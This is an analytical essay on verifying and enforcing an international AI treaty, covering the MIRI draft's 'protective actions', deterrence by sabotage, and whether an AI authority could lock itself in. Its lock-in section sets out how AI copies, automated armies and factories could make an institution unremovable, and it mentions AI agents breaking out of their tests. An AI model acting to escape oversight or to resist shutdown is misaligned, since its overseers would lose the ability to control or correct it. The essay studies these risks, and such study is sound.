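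Confidential computing lets the data stay at the owner's site. A protected part of the chip runs a program that both sides have approved and releases only the answer. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a trial by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which each party kept its data hidden from the others. Harack thinks companies and safety institutes could use this approach widely now, but he would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the US or China. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology.

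These techniques protect models from being copied better than they protect people's privacy. Someone who received one yes-or-no answer a second would need about 500,000 years to copy a model made of a trillion 16-bit numbers, but a single answer can reveal that a particular patient has HIV. So the hospital would need to know what the tests check. Inspectors have a reason to keep the tests secret, though, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass. Baker and colleagues suggest an approved program that limits what any secret test can do, for example by letting it send questions to a model but not read the numbers inside. A similar rule could stop tests from looking up individual patients.

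The protections are also not ready for a treaty. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Separate devices attached to the network might take only months to design and install. Ansari cites an estimate that new features inside chips would take up to four years to develop, and another four to reach enough chips. A government that signed a treaty in a hurry, perhaps after an AI disaster, would have to start with human inspectors and informants, who can see and repeat far more than a well-designed program. The draft by Scher and colleagues starts this way, giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

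### From bank messages to terrorists, and from bombs to tsunamis

Even good technology cannot stop governments from finding a new use for information once somebody collects it. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained messages by subpoena from SWIFT's American data centre to trace terrorists' money. SWIFT negotiated some limits, and its representatives could watch the searches. Bank customers did not know about the programme until the *New York Times* and other newspapers revealed it in June 2006.

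Europeans then spent years trying to control it. SWIFT stopped storing messages between European banks in the US at the end of 2009, and in February 2010 the European Parliament rejected an agreement that would have restored American access. That July it accepted a revised one, under which Europol, the EU's police agency, must check each American request. Europol had approved every request when, in March 2011, the body that supervised its handling of data reported that the written requests were too vague to check properly.

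The US could act alone in 2001 because a copy of the data was on American soil. An AI authority that stored its logs in Virginia might receive the same kind of order, unless the treaty gave it legal immunity and the US respected that. The EU also used SWIFT's network to punish Iran, through a regulation that led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks in March 2012.

Monitoring systems can also be put to harmless new uses, as the nuclear test-ban sensors were. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never come into force, but its preparatory organisation runs about 300 stations that detect explosions and radioactive particles. In December 2004 the stations recorded the earthquake that caused the Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, but the organisation had no arrangement for passing its data to tsunami warning centres. Its members agreed to a trial of data sharing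 in 2005 and approved a permanent service in 2006.

The members made this change openly, and the data described the earth and the sea, so nobody lost privacy. Host countries also kept some control. Several Russian stations stopped sending data for days after a deadly explosion at a Russian military test site in August 2019. A power reading from a data centre is fairly similar to a seismic reading in these respects, but a log of patients' records is closer to a bank message.

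### China's suspicions about Nvidia's chips

Fear of hidden controls has already affected the trade in AI chips. In July 2025 the US let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" (hidden means of access) in the H20. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors or remote off-switches, and argued that such features would help hackers.

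The regulator published no technical evidence. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a motive to cast doubt on Nvidia's. But the US government was interested in tracking chips. Eight days earlier, its AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location checks for advanced chips. In August, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers.

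Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Within six months of becoming law, it would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location. A bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House, but Congress ended the year without passing either. In December, Nvidia said it had built optional software that let customers check where their chips were. The software would time messages between the chips and Nvidia's servers, much like the method Ansari describes.

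China would probably be no more willing to trust a treaty that relied on features inside American chips. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can inspect the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so Nvidia could not fully prove that a location feature did nothing else. They see more promise in separate, simpler devices that both countries could examine or build together. With such devices, the US would not have to trust Chinese chips either.

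### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

Checking data centres, however thoroughly, would not stop someone who needed only a laptop. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Research may one day produce a technology with which a single person or small group could devastate civilisation.
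2. Among billions of people, some would want to use it.
3. Governments cannot at present watch people closely enough to stop nearly all of them, or make every country try.
4. Blocking the invention everywhere, or changing everyone's motives, would probably not be reliable enough.
5. Civilisation would then need extremely effective preventive policing in every country to survive.

To show what this policing might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings and alerts officers when somebody seems to be making a forbidden weapon. He does not claim that a technology requiring such policing exists, or that states should build the system now. But he thinks the possibility of such a technology is a reason to develop the ability to build the system.

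Ordinary policing would fail in his example. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 of them, and police who stopped 99 per cent would still miss eight.

The main objection is that a single political change could turn a system for checking AI chips into a tool of tyranny. Edward Snowden, who leaked documents on American surveillance in 2013, called this kind of danger "turnkey tyranny", in which a new leader turns existing equipment on a public that has no way to resist. Something similar happened in the Netherlands, where officials recorded people's religion in population registers for ordinary administrative reasons. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used these records to find Jews.

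Bostrom accepts that building such a system would create this risk, even if its builders never meant to misuse it. He suggests safeguards could reduce it, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve access, but a dictator who controlled all of them would not be bound by the rule. The argument for total surveillance is therefore convincing only if the forbidden technology is both nearly certain to cause a catastrophe and easy enough for individuals to use. If the technology needs a large factory or data centre, governments can watch the building instead.

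### From data centres to people

The number of sites to monitor depends on the size threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. That would mean about 2,000 sites if each held 10,000 chips, or about 1.2 million if each held 17, just above the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The real number would be much lower because many chips are in very large data centres, but a low threshold would still cover hospitals, universities and small companies.

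Inspectors looking for hidden data centres would shift their attention from machines towards people. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller ones are hard to tell apart from ordinary buildings, so inspectors would depend more on financial records, informants and interviews. Two of the eight proposals also call for monitoring where AI researchers work. A researcher might then come under suspicion for leaving a well-known laboratory without saying where she was going.

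A ban on AI research would also lead to surveillance, because measuring electricity use can't detect ideas. So would a rule against using AI to design weapons, because inspectors might have to read suspicious conversations with AI systems, or have software read everyone's.

Developers could also spread one training job over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that this will become practical, and conclude that verification would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. The pressure to monitor smaller sites would also grow as the compute needed for a given capability fell. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly so that nobody ever has a reason to monitor home computers. Their plan would monitor thousands of specialists now to avoid monitoring billions of people later, which makes sense only if the restrictions succeed.

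A treaty could avoid most of this by covering only sites with more than 10,000 chips and recording only the amount and type of computing. Inspectors would not visit the hospital group, but they would also miss anyone who had learned to do something dangerous with 500 chips.

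## Would it need armed force?

Inspectors can discover that a government is breaking an AI treaty, but they cannot make it stop. A ban that nobody will enforce may fail against the government most determined to break it, and Scher and colleagues think a single failure could kill everyone. An authority with its own bombers might prevent that failure, but it would also be the hardest kind to resist. The main proposals for a ban therefore give the authority no army and leave any use of force to its member states.

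### From a warning to an attack

Enforcement would normally begin with a question and become harsher if the answer was unsatisfactory. The table shows who would decide each step under the MIRI draft.

| Step | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for an explanation | Any member | The accused government has five days to explain itself |
| Short-notice inspection | The US and China, by consensus | A country outside the treaty can refuse |
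| Ban on chip sales | The members and their technical agency | The country keeps the chips it already has |
| Sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans | Each member for itself, or the UN Security Council for every country | They can take years to work |
| Sabotage, usually by computer | Any member acting alone | The damage may spread, or the victim may blame the wrong country |
| Seizing or destroying chips | Any member acting alone | It may start a war |

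Cutting off the supply of chips is the most promising peaceful step, because so few companies make them. But a country that already had 10,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's upper limit, in about three days. The run would be over before the deadline for explaining it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same chips about ten months, leaving more time to pressure the country.

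Sanctions are usually slower than that. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran over its nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran accepted strict limits in July 2015. Sanctions on North Korea also began in 2006, and the country has continued to build nuclear weapons.

Sabotage can work without an open attack. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the US and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. It also spread to computers in other countries.

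### What the UN Charter allows

The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to international peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

Many lawyers think a state may also use pre-emptive force, which means striking first when an attack is about to happen. They often cite Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State who protested after British forces burned an American steamer in 1837. He argued that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time to deliberate. Preventive force is military action against a threat that is expected but not imminent, and most lawyers consider it illegal without the Council's approval. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General advised any state with a good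 case for preventive action to put it to the Council.

The MIRI draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and calls the force it permits "pre-emptive". Scher and colleagues argue that states may have to act before anyone has built superintelligence because of the scale and speed of the threat. But bombing a half-finished data centre would normally count as preventive rather than pre-emptive, since nobody would yet have a dangerous system to attack with.

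A new treaty could not make such attacks lawful simply by declaring them so. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, UN members' duties under the Charter take priority over their other agreements, and a country that never joined the AI treaty would not have consented to the attacks. The treaty's members could perhaps consent in advance. The African Union's founding act has such a clause, which lets the Union intervene in a member state over war crimes or genocide.

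The Security Council could lawfully authorise an attack on a data centre if it judged the AI project there a threat to peace. But each of its five permanent members could veto an attack on itself. In 1946, Bernard Baruch wanted to abolish that protection in matters of atomic energy.

### Yudkowsky and the rogue data centre

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the best-known proposal for using force. In an essay for TIME on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, states should fear war less than a breach of the halt and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

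Some readers took this as a call for violence, or even for nuclear attacks on countries that refused to sign. Over the next two days Yudkowsky added that he meant lawful force by states to uphold a treaty, and that he still opposed the first use of nuclear weapons. He would accept the risk that the country under attack might retaliate with nuclear weapons. He agreed that threatening a country that had not signed would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt his plan.

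His later essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* compares such force to the penalties for not paying taxes, which people can avoid because everyone knows the rule. Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He would have diplomats warn North Korea that conventional weapons will destroy the site unless it is shut down. He thinks North Korea would probably not respond with nuclear weapons, but he would go ahead despite the risk. He rejects attacks by individuals on AI companies, and says they would not stop AI because other companies would buy the chips.

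Whether bombing a data centre would save lives depends on how dangerous the site is. As a rough calculation, suppose an air strike carried a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people. The expected toll would be 50 million, or 0.6 per cent of the world's population. If the strike removed all the danger from the data centre, it would save more lives on average than it took if the site had more than a 0.6 per cent chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky thinks the chance is far higher once AI becomes powerful enough. But a leader who thought a site had one chance in 10,000 of causing extinction would be wrong to bomb it, and nobody knows how to measure the chance to within a factor of 100.

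The comparison with taxes also depends on clear rules and an independent judge. A taxpayer can look up what she owes and appeal to a court. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the agency could change the training limits overnight, and the evidence against a country might come from secret intelligence. A government that believed it had obeyed the rules might not understand why it had received an ultimatum, or might see it as a pretext.

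### Protective actions in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty turns Yudkowsky's idea into a procedure. A member that had credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could take "protective actions" against any country or group, whether or not it had joined. These could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing the facilities. The member would have to:

- use force only as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations"
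- keep the action necessary and proportionate, and limit harm to civilians "wherever practical"
- take no territory or resources and not try to overthrow the government
- publish a statement, when security allowed, of what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop
- stop once the coalition had certified that the threat was over

Other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules and not to treat it as aggression. Scher and colleagues spell out these terms, which similar agreements often leave unstated, because a clear threat deters better and written limits may prevent abuse.

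The rules on who can decide to attack are much weaker than the rules on how to conduct an attack. A member could bomb a suspected site without anyone's permission, even though inspectors could visit it at short notice only if the US and China both agreed. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards and could call for sanctions if the attacker had broken the rules. But the Council acts by consensus, so the US or China could probably block a finding against itself.

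An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a council of 15 countries. The five permanent members of the Security Council would each have a seat, and a conference where every treaty member has one vote would elect the other ten. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so eight countries could condemn an attack even if the attacker and its allies objected. This gives small countries more protection than the later draft, although the council would still review an attack only after it had happened.

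The exception for time-sensitive situations could also apply so often that the rule about last resorts would have little effect. A very large model might consist of a trillion numbers, which at two bytes each take up two terabytes and fit on a drive the size of a phone. Once training is over, somebody can carry a copy away, and destroying the data centre no longer destroys the model. A state planning an attack would therefore want to act early, when it knew least about what the developers were building.

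Under the draft, any unauthorised training above its limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence, so an ordinary company that exceeded them could also be in danger. The proportionality rule should protect the company from being bombed, but the attacking state would be the first to judge what was proportionate.

### Deterrence by sabotage, with no authority

States might threaten one another's AI projects even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

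Their argument starts from a world with no central authority, where each state has to protect itself. A state that rushes to build superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and dominate the others. Either way, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, first by secretly interfering with training runs and perhaps eventually by attacking data centres. Knowing this, no state would openly bid for dominance.

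Hendrycks and colleagues present this partly as a description of the current situation. To keep that situation stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would respond to each provocation, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

People who fear a world authority may find this attractive, because there is no agency for anyone to capture. But there is no procedure for checking the evidence, and only countries with strong intelligence services and weapons could take part. Kenya would be as exposed to a reckless American project as China would be, but could do nothing about it.

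*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises several objections to the scheme. Sabotage may become much harder as developers improve their security, perhaps with AI systems that find and repair weaknesses in software. If cyberattacks stopped working, missiles would be the only remaining threat. A government might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a new model there. Each side also has to believe that the other would attack, and a leader who did not believe this could start a war by accident.

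Even successful sabotage might only delay AI development. Researchers would keep improving algorithms and chips, and might eventually no longer need large data centres that an enemy could bomb. But *Against racing to AGI* does not reject deterrence, since an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and nobody can say whether deterrence or the race is more dangerous. It prefers agreements with inspections and penalties, but acknowledges that few people have proposed concrete penalties.

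Leaders do not always attack a rival who is catching up. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The two countries have avoided nuclear war since, so the danger American officials feared was real but tolerable. Scher and colleagues would reply that an uncontrolled superintelligence would not be tolerable for anyone.

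### Israel's attack on Osirak

In the nuclear age, states have used force against a country under inspection in three well-documented cases. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Israel wanted to strike before the reactor started up, partly because bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

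Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors had reported no violation. The agency did not request or approve the raid, and its director, Sigvard Eklund, said Israel had in effect attacked the inspection system too. On 19 June the Security Council, including the US, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear sites to the IAEA, but imposed no sanctions.

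Yudkowsky argues that without the raid Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources, found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and the inspectors, who had been able to watch the reactor, had missed the programme that replaced it.

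An attack on a data centre could have the same effect. The government might spread its remaining chips over many small buildings and put its researchers under military secrecy.

### The invasion of Iraq in 2003

In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and warned of "serious consequences". Inspectors returned that month. The US and Britain later argued that this resolution, together with older ones from the Gulf War, authorized them to invade. France, Russia and others disagreed. In March 2003 the US and Britain gave up seeking a resolution that supported them more clearly, and invaded anyway.

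The inspectors did not want the war. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Council on 7 March that the remaining work would take months. The IAEA disputed the American claims about a nuclear programme. American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The war and the fighting that followed killed more than 100,000 civilians.

Kofi Annan, then the UN Secretary-General, called the invasion of Iraq illegal in 2004, but the Security Council did not punish the US or Britain, which could both have vetoed any penalty. The MIRI draft would forbid a war to overthrow a government and is meant to keep any use of force narrow and brief. Still, in 2003 the US and Britain used the Council's demands to justify a war that its own inspectors considered premature. Members of an AI authority could use an unanswered request to inspect a data centre in the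 same way.

### The attacks on Iran in June 2025

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal began to break down when the US left it in 2018. By mid-June 2025, according to the IAEA, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs. On 12 June the agency's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find that Iran was not complying with its inspection agreement, the first such finding against Iran in almost twenty years.

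Israel attacked the next day, the US bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire began two days later. The IAEA had not authorised the attacks and had no power to do so. During the war its director, Rafael Grossi, said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations months before, so the IAEA's finding against Iran was probably not the cause of the attack. But it gave Israel and the US a better argument for attacking, and Iranian officials accused Grossi of having prepared the way for the attacks.

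The Security Council did not condemn the attackers as it had in 1981. This time one of them had a veto.

The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set Iran's programme back by up to two years, but the strikes also made the programme harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July, and the remaining inspectors left. In September it agreed to let them return in stages, but European governments had already begun restoring UN sanctions, which came back into force at the end of that month. In November the IAEA's board passed another critical resolution, and Iran then declared the September agreement void. The agency could no longer verify how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was.

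The finding of June 2025 could make future inspectors more cautious. Some board members may vote against a finding they believe is true if they expect powerful members to treat it as grounds for an attack. A government that fears attack also has less reason to show inspectors where its most valuable equipment is, whether that equipment is centrifuges or AI chips.

### Leaving the choice of targets to the strongest

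The inspectors did not command or authorise force in any of these cases. States decided for themselves, as they would under the MIRI draft. This arrangement does avoid a world army. The UN's founders planned something closer to one, and Article 43 of the Charter requires members to make troops available to the Security Council under special agreements. No country has ever signed such an agreement, so the Council can only authorise states to fight, and they sometimes do so without its approval.

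An AI authority without armed forces could not bomb anyone on its director's orders, and anyone who captured it would gain no weapons. But the use of force would then depend on which countries were able to attack which others. Israel and the US attacked Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. Nobody bombed North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

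For AI, the pattern would be worst where the danger was greatest. Suppose inspectors found an illegal training run in Brazil and another in Virginia, where someone is more likely to build superintelligence. The US could destroy the Brazilian data centre at little risk to itself. Only a few countries could destroy the one in Virginia, and they would risk nuclear war by trying.

Supporters of the draft have a partial answer, because the US and China could restrain each other without bombs. If one broke the agreement, the other could resume its training runs, and both would lose the safety the agreement was meant to provide. This threat would work if both governments believed that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. But if either believed that the winner could control it, the threat would restart the race.

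Scher and colleagues also mention ways to make attacks less necessary. The US and China could install switches that could permanently shut down each other's chip clusters, or place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the treaty. The draft includes neither idea. Both would make a powerful country easier to punish, but only if it agreed to them before it had violations to hide.

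## Could such an authority ever be removed?

An authority without an army needs its members' help to enforce anything, so they could end it by withholding that help. The fear of lock-in is that an authority could stop needing its members, who could then no longer end it this way. An economist studying the dictatorships of the twentieth century made an early version of this argument.

### Why totalitarian regimes ended

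In "The totalitarian threat" (in Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks*), Bryan Caplan asks why the worst governments of the twentieth century did not last longer. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, but he argues that the Soviet Union and China changed because new leaders took over, not because their systems worked badly. Stalin and Mao were secure in power while millions of their people starved, and reform came later, when conditions were better. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that he then lost control of.

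Caplan thinks these successors lost faith largely because they could compare their countries with freer ones, where people were richer and happier. A regime can shut out foreign influence, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it then stops learning from other countries and may fall so far behind that a rival can overthrow it at little risk.

A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no freer neighbours to demoralise its officials and no competitors to overtake it if it stagnated. Its leaders would still die, but Caplan suggests that life-extending technology could make successions rare, and that brain scans or genetic tests could keep sceptics out of the ruling party. He thinks better surveillance of the public would matter less, because the real threat to the regime comes from secret doubters near the top.

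In North Korea, the Kim family has passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, even though neighbouring South Korea is far richer and freer. This weakens his claim that free neighbours are an effective check, but it also supports his view that totalitarian rule could have lasted longer elsewhere.

### Caplan's 5 per cent

Caplan estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. He also estimated how that probability would change under different conditions.

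| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None, given what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic tests for personality become cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use them | 3% |
| The same tests exist, but governments regulate them extensively | 10% |

These figures rest on his judgement of a few regimes, and he admits that the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as basically one observation. They also imply that he saw at most about a one-in-five chance of a single world state in that period, since 25 per cent of 20 per cent is already 5 per cent.

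Much of the 250-fold gap between the second and third rows follows from the definition of a world government, which can hardly exist alongside as many independent countries as there are today. The gap is therefore weaker evidence against unification than it appears. Caplan's more debatable claim is that a single world state would have a one-in-four chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, even though he expects any such state to begin democratically.

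Nick Bostrom suggested to Bryan Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that if the democratic government became totalitarian, no free country would be left outside it. Bostrom had also argued that a country with a breakthrough in AI might subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan found this highly implausible, because modern communications would let other countries catch up before it could do so. But a joint AI project with a legal ban on rivals would stop others from catching up.

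These percentages would apply only if the authority grew into something like a world government, because the members of an ordinary AI inspectorate would remain separate countries.

### A single decision-maker need not be a tyrant

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a broader category that includes what Caplan feared. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced.

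An AI licensor would not be a singleton under this definition. It could refuse permission for a training run, but it could not tax anyone or stop its members from abolishing it.

Bostrom thinks a good singleton could end arms races and prevent one state from using a technological lead to seize most of the world's resources. But he warns that "all the eggs are in one basket". People under a bad singleton could not emigrate to escape it or look to better-run neighbours as an example, although a good one could deliberately preserve different societies within itself.

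He also thinks a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if it could detect and prevent every internal challenge. Permanence would be less frightening if what lasted were a fair procedure. For example, voters in a permanent world republic could still replace the government and change its laws, even if nobody could overthrow the republic. The worst case would be a permanent authority whose rulers' goals were also permanent.

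### How AI could preserve an institution

For years, there was little technical argument for this possibility. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had suggested that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" and said no in-depth report supported it, though he had linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

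In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. This could happen if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself. The three writers do not predict that anyone will do this.

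Applied to an AI authority, the mechanism would work roughly like this:

1. The founders train an AI system to understand the authority's goals and save an exact copy. Judges reinterpret a written constitution from one generation to the next, but the saved system could answer a question centuries later just as it would have on the first day.
2. The authority keeps many copies in different places and compares them regularly, so that intact copies can replace damaged ones.
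3. Further copies do the work of officials. They do not grow old, and if experience changes an official's aims, the authority can restart it from the saved version.
4. Automated police and soldiers carry out the officials' orders.
5. Machines run the power stations, mines and chip factories, so people cannot stop the authority by going on strike or refusing to pay taxes.
6. No state or rival project outside the authority is strong enough to defeat it.

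The third step would solve the problem of succession, because the regime would never need a new generation of leaders to screen for loyalty, as the one Caplan imagined would. The sixth step would remove the regime's competitors.

The second step can be very reliable. Suppose the authority keeps ten copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and replaces any failed copies annually. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Over a million years, the chance is about 10⁻¹⁴. But every copy would share any hidden flaw in the original, so one trigger might disable all ten together.

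The fourth step removes a check that has often mattered, because machines built to obey would not refuse orders as people can. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

The argument holds only if developers can make AI pursue the intended goals and keep pursuing them. Nobody can guarantee this today, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke out of their tests. If the AI turned against the authority's founders, they would lose control, but the public might not regain it. The argument also holds only if machines can maintain an entire industrial economy, including the chip supply chain. Until they can, the authority would depend on a great many human workers.

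### How often international organisations die

The historical record seems to suggest that such an authority could be removed. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 international organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist. These had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had ended within 20 years. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) cites a different dataset with a similar rate, in which 200 of 534 organisations had ceased to exist.

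*What Kills International Organizations?* identifies wars and other outside shocks as a leading cause of death. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, security organisations died more often than average, while those with worldwide membership were more likely to survive. A global AI authority would belong to both groups, so her findings do not clearly predict whether it would last.

The overall rate probably exaggerates how fragile such an authority would be. Many of the 561 bodies were small or regional, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds only 21 deaths of major organizations since 1815. A dissolved body's work may also pass to a successor. The League of Nations formally ended in April 1946 and transferred its buildings and archives to the United Nations.

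An international body with considerable powers can still lose them. European states created a commission in 1856 to manage shipping on the lower Danube. It had its own ships, police and courts, and it survived for more than 80 years. But its police could not have fought an army, and in 1938 Britain and France agreed to hand most of its powers to Romania, which controlled the river's mouth.

Other organisations keep their offices but achieve very little. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examined international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and counted them as alive if they met at least once a year and made some progress towards their goals. About 52 per cent qualified. Nearly 38 per cent were "zombies", which kept operating but made little progress, and around 10 per cent were effectively dead, often existing in name alone. The Arab Maghreb Union became dormant four months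 after its founding in 1988 and later went 18 years without a full meeting.

Gray's 10 per cent is compatible with the 39 per cent in the larger dataset, because she studied one kind of organisation over a shorter period and counted some bodies as dead that nobody had formally dissolved. She argues that organisations decline when they cannot attract good staff or let them act independently. An AI authority that paid badly might therefore achieve little while continuing to exist, long before it became tyrannical.

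States can also leave, usually by giving notice. Law professor Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. Withdrawals from organisations are rarer. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 from 493 organisations since 1945, or roughly three a year. One departure seldom destroys an organisation. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an organisation is more likely to cease to exist when a larger share of its members leaves, but organisations often survive the exit of a region's dominant state, which may return after reforms.

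### Why the record does not settle the matter

Every organisation in these datasets depended on people and governments that could stop supporting it. Its members paid dues, their citizens staffed its offices, and it had to ask them for soldiers if it needed force. When it lost enough of this support, the organisation died or became a zombie. The lock-in argument concerns an authority that earns its own income, uses copies of its own AI as staff and commands its own machines. No such organisation has existed, so the 39 per cent death rate is almost no evidence of how long one would last.

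The record is still good evidence about the early years of an AI authority, when it would have human staff and a budget from its members. The members could then defund it about as easily as any other international body.

Rules can be much harder to remove than organisations, even without advanced AI. Amending the UN Charter requires two thirds of the members to ratify the change, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The members enlarged the Council from 11 seats to 15 in 1965, but no permanent member has lost its veto, because each can block any amendment that would remove it. Other countries can still ignore the Council, at some risk, or leave the UN, as Indonesia did for over a year in the 1960s. An AI authority with similar rules might keep a privileged group in charge for generations, though member countries could still leave.

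### The point of no return

Whether the members could remove the authority against its will depends on who has the chips, the most capable AI and armed force. Suppose they vote to dissolve it and the director refuses to leave. If the members control the data centres, they can cut the electricity, which will work unless the AI has been copied elsewhere. If the authority controls the data centres but the members have AI that is nearly as good, they can defend their computer networks while they prepare to act. If the authority has the chips and the best AI but no armed force, the members can send soldiers into the data centres. An authority that had all three could ignore the vote.

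| Body | Who holds the chips | Who holds the most capable AI | Who holds the means of force | Could the members remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency in the MIRI draft | Existing owners, under monitoring | Companies, which keep their older models | Member states | Yes |
| MacAskill's project before AGI | The project, in data centres on founders' territory | The project, with a limited lead | Member states | Yes |
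| MacAskill's project with AGI far ahead of any rival | The project, in the same places | The project | Member states | Uncertain |
| An authority with automated armies and factories | The authority | The authority | The authority | No |

In practice, only the strongest members may be able to remove the authority. The US and China could end the MIRI agency by withdrawing their support, but Kenya could not. If one member had captured the authority, the others would have to force that member's government to give up control, which would be much harder than closing an office in Geneva.

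The authority would probably become impossible to remove before it held all three assets, because sufficiently capable AI could help it acquire the other two, for example by designing weapons that the members' armies could not stop. The third row of the table is therefore the most worrying. In that case, the project's treaty would be unchanged and the founders' soldiers would still outnumber its guards, but the members might no longer be able to dissolve it by vote.

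The authority could become independent of its members without anyone noticing. It would know more than they did about what its AI could do, and each step towards independence could have a sensible purpose. Automated guards could protect a model from thieves, and the authority's own power station could protect it from blackouts, but together these would also protect the model from members who wanted to seize it or shut it down.

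### A ban that anyone can end

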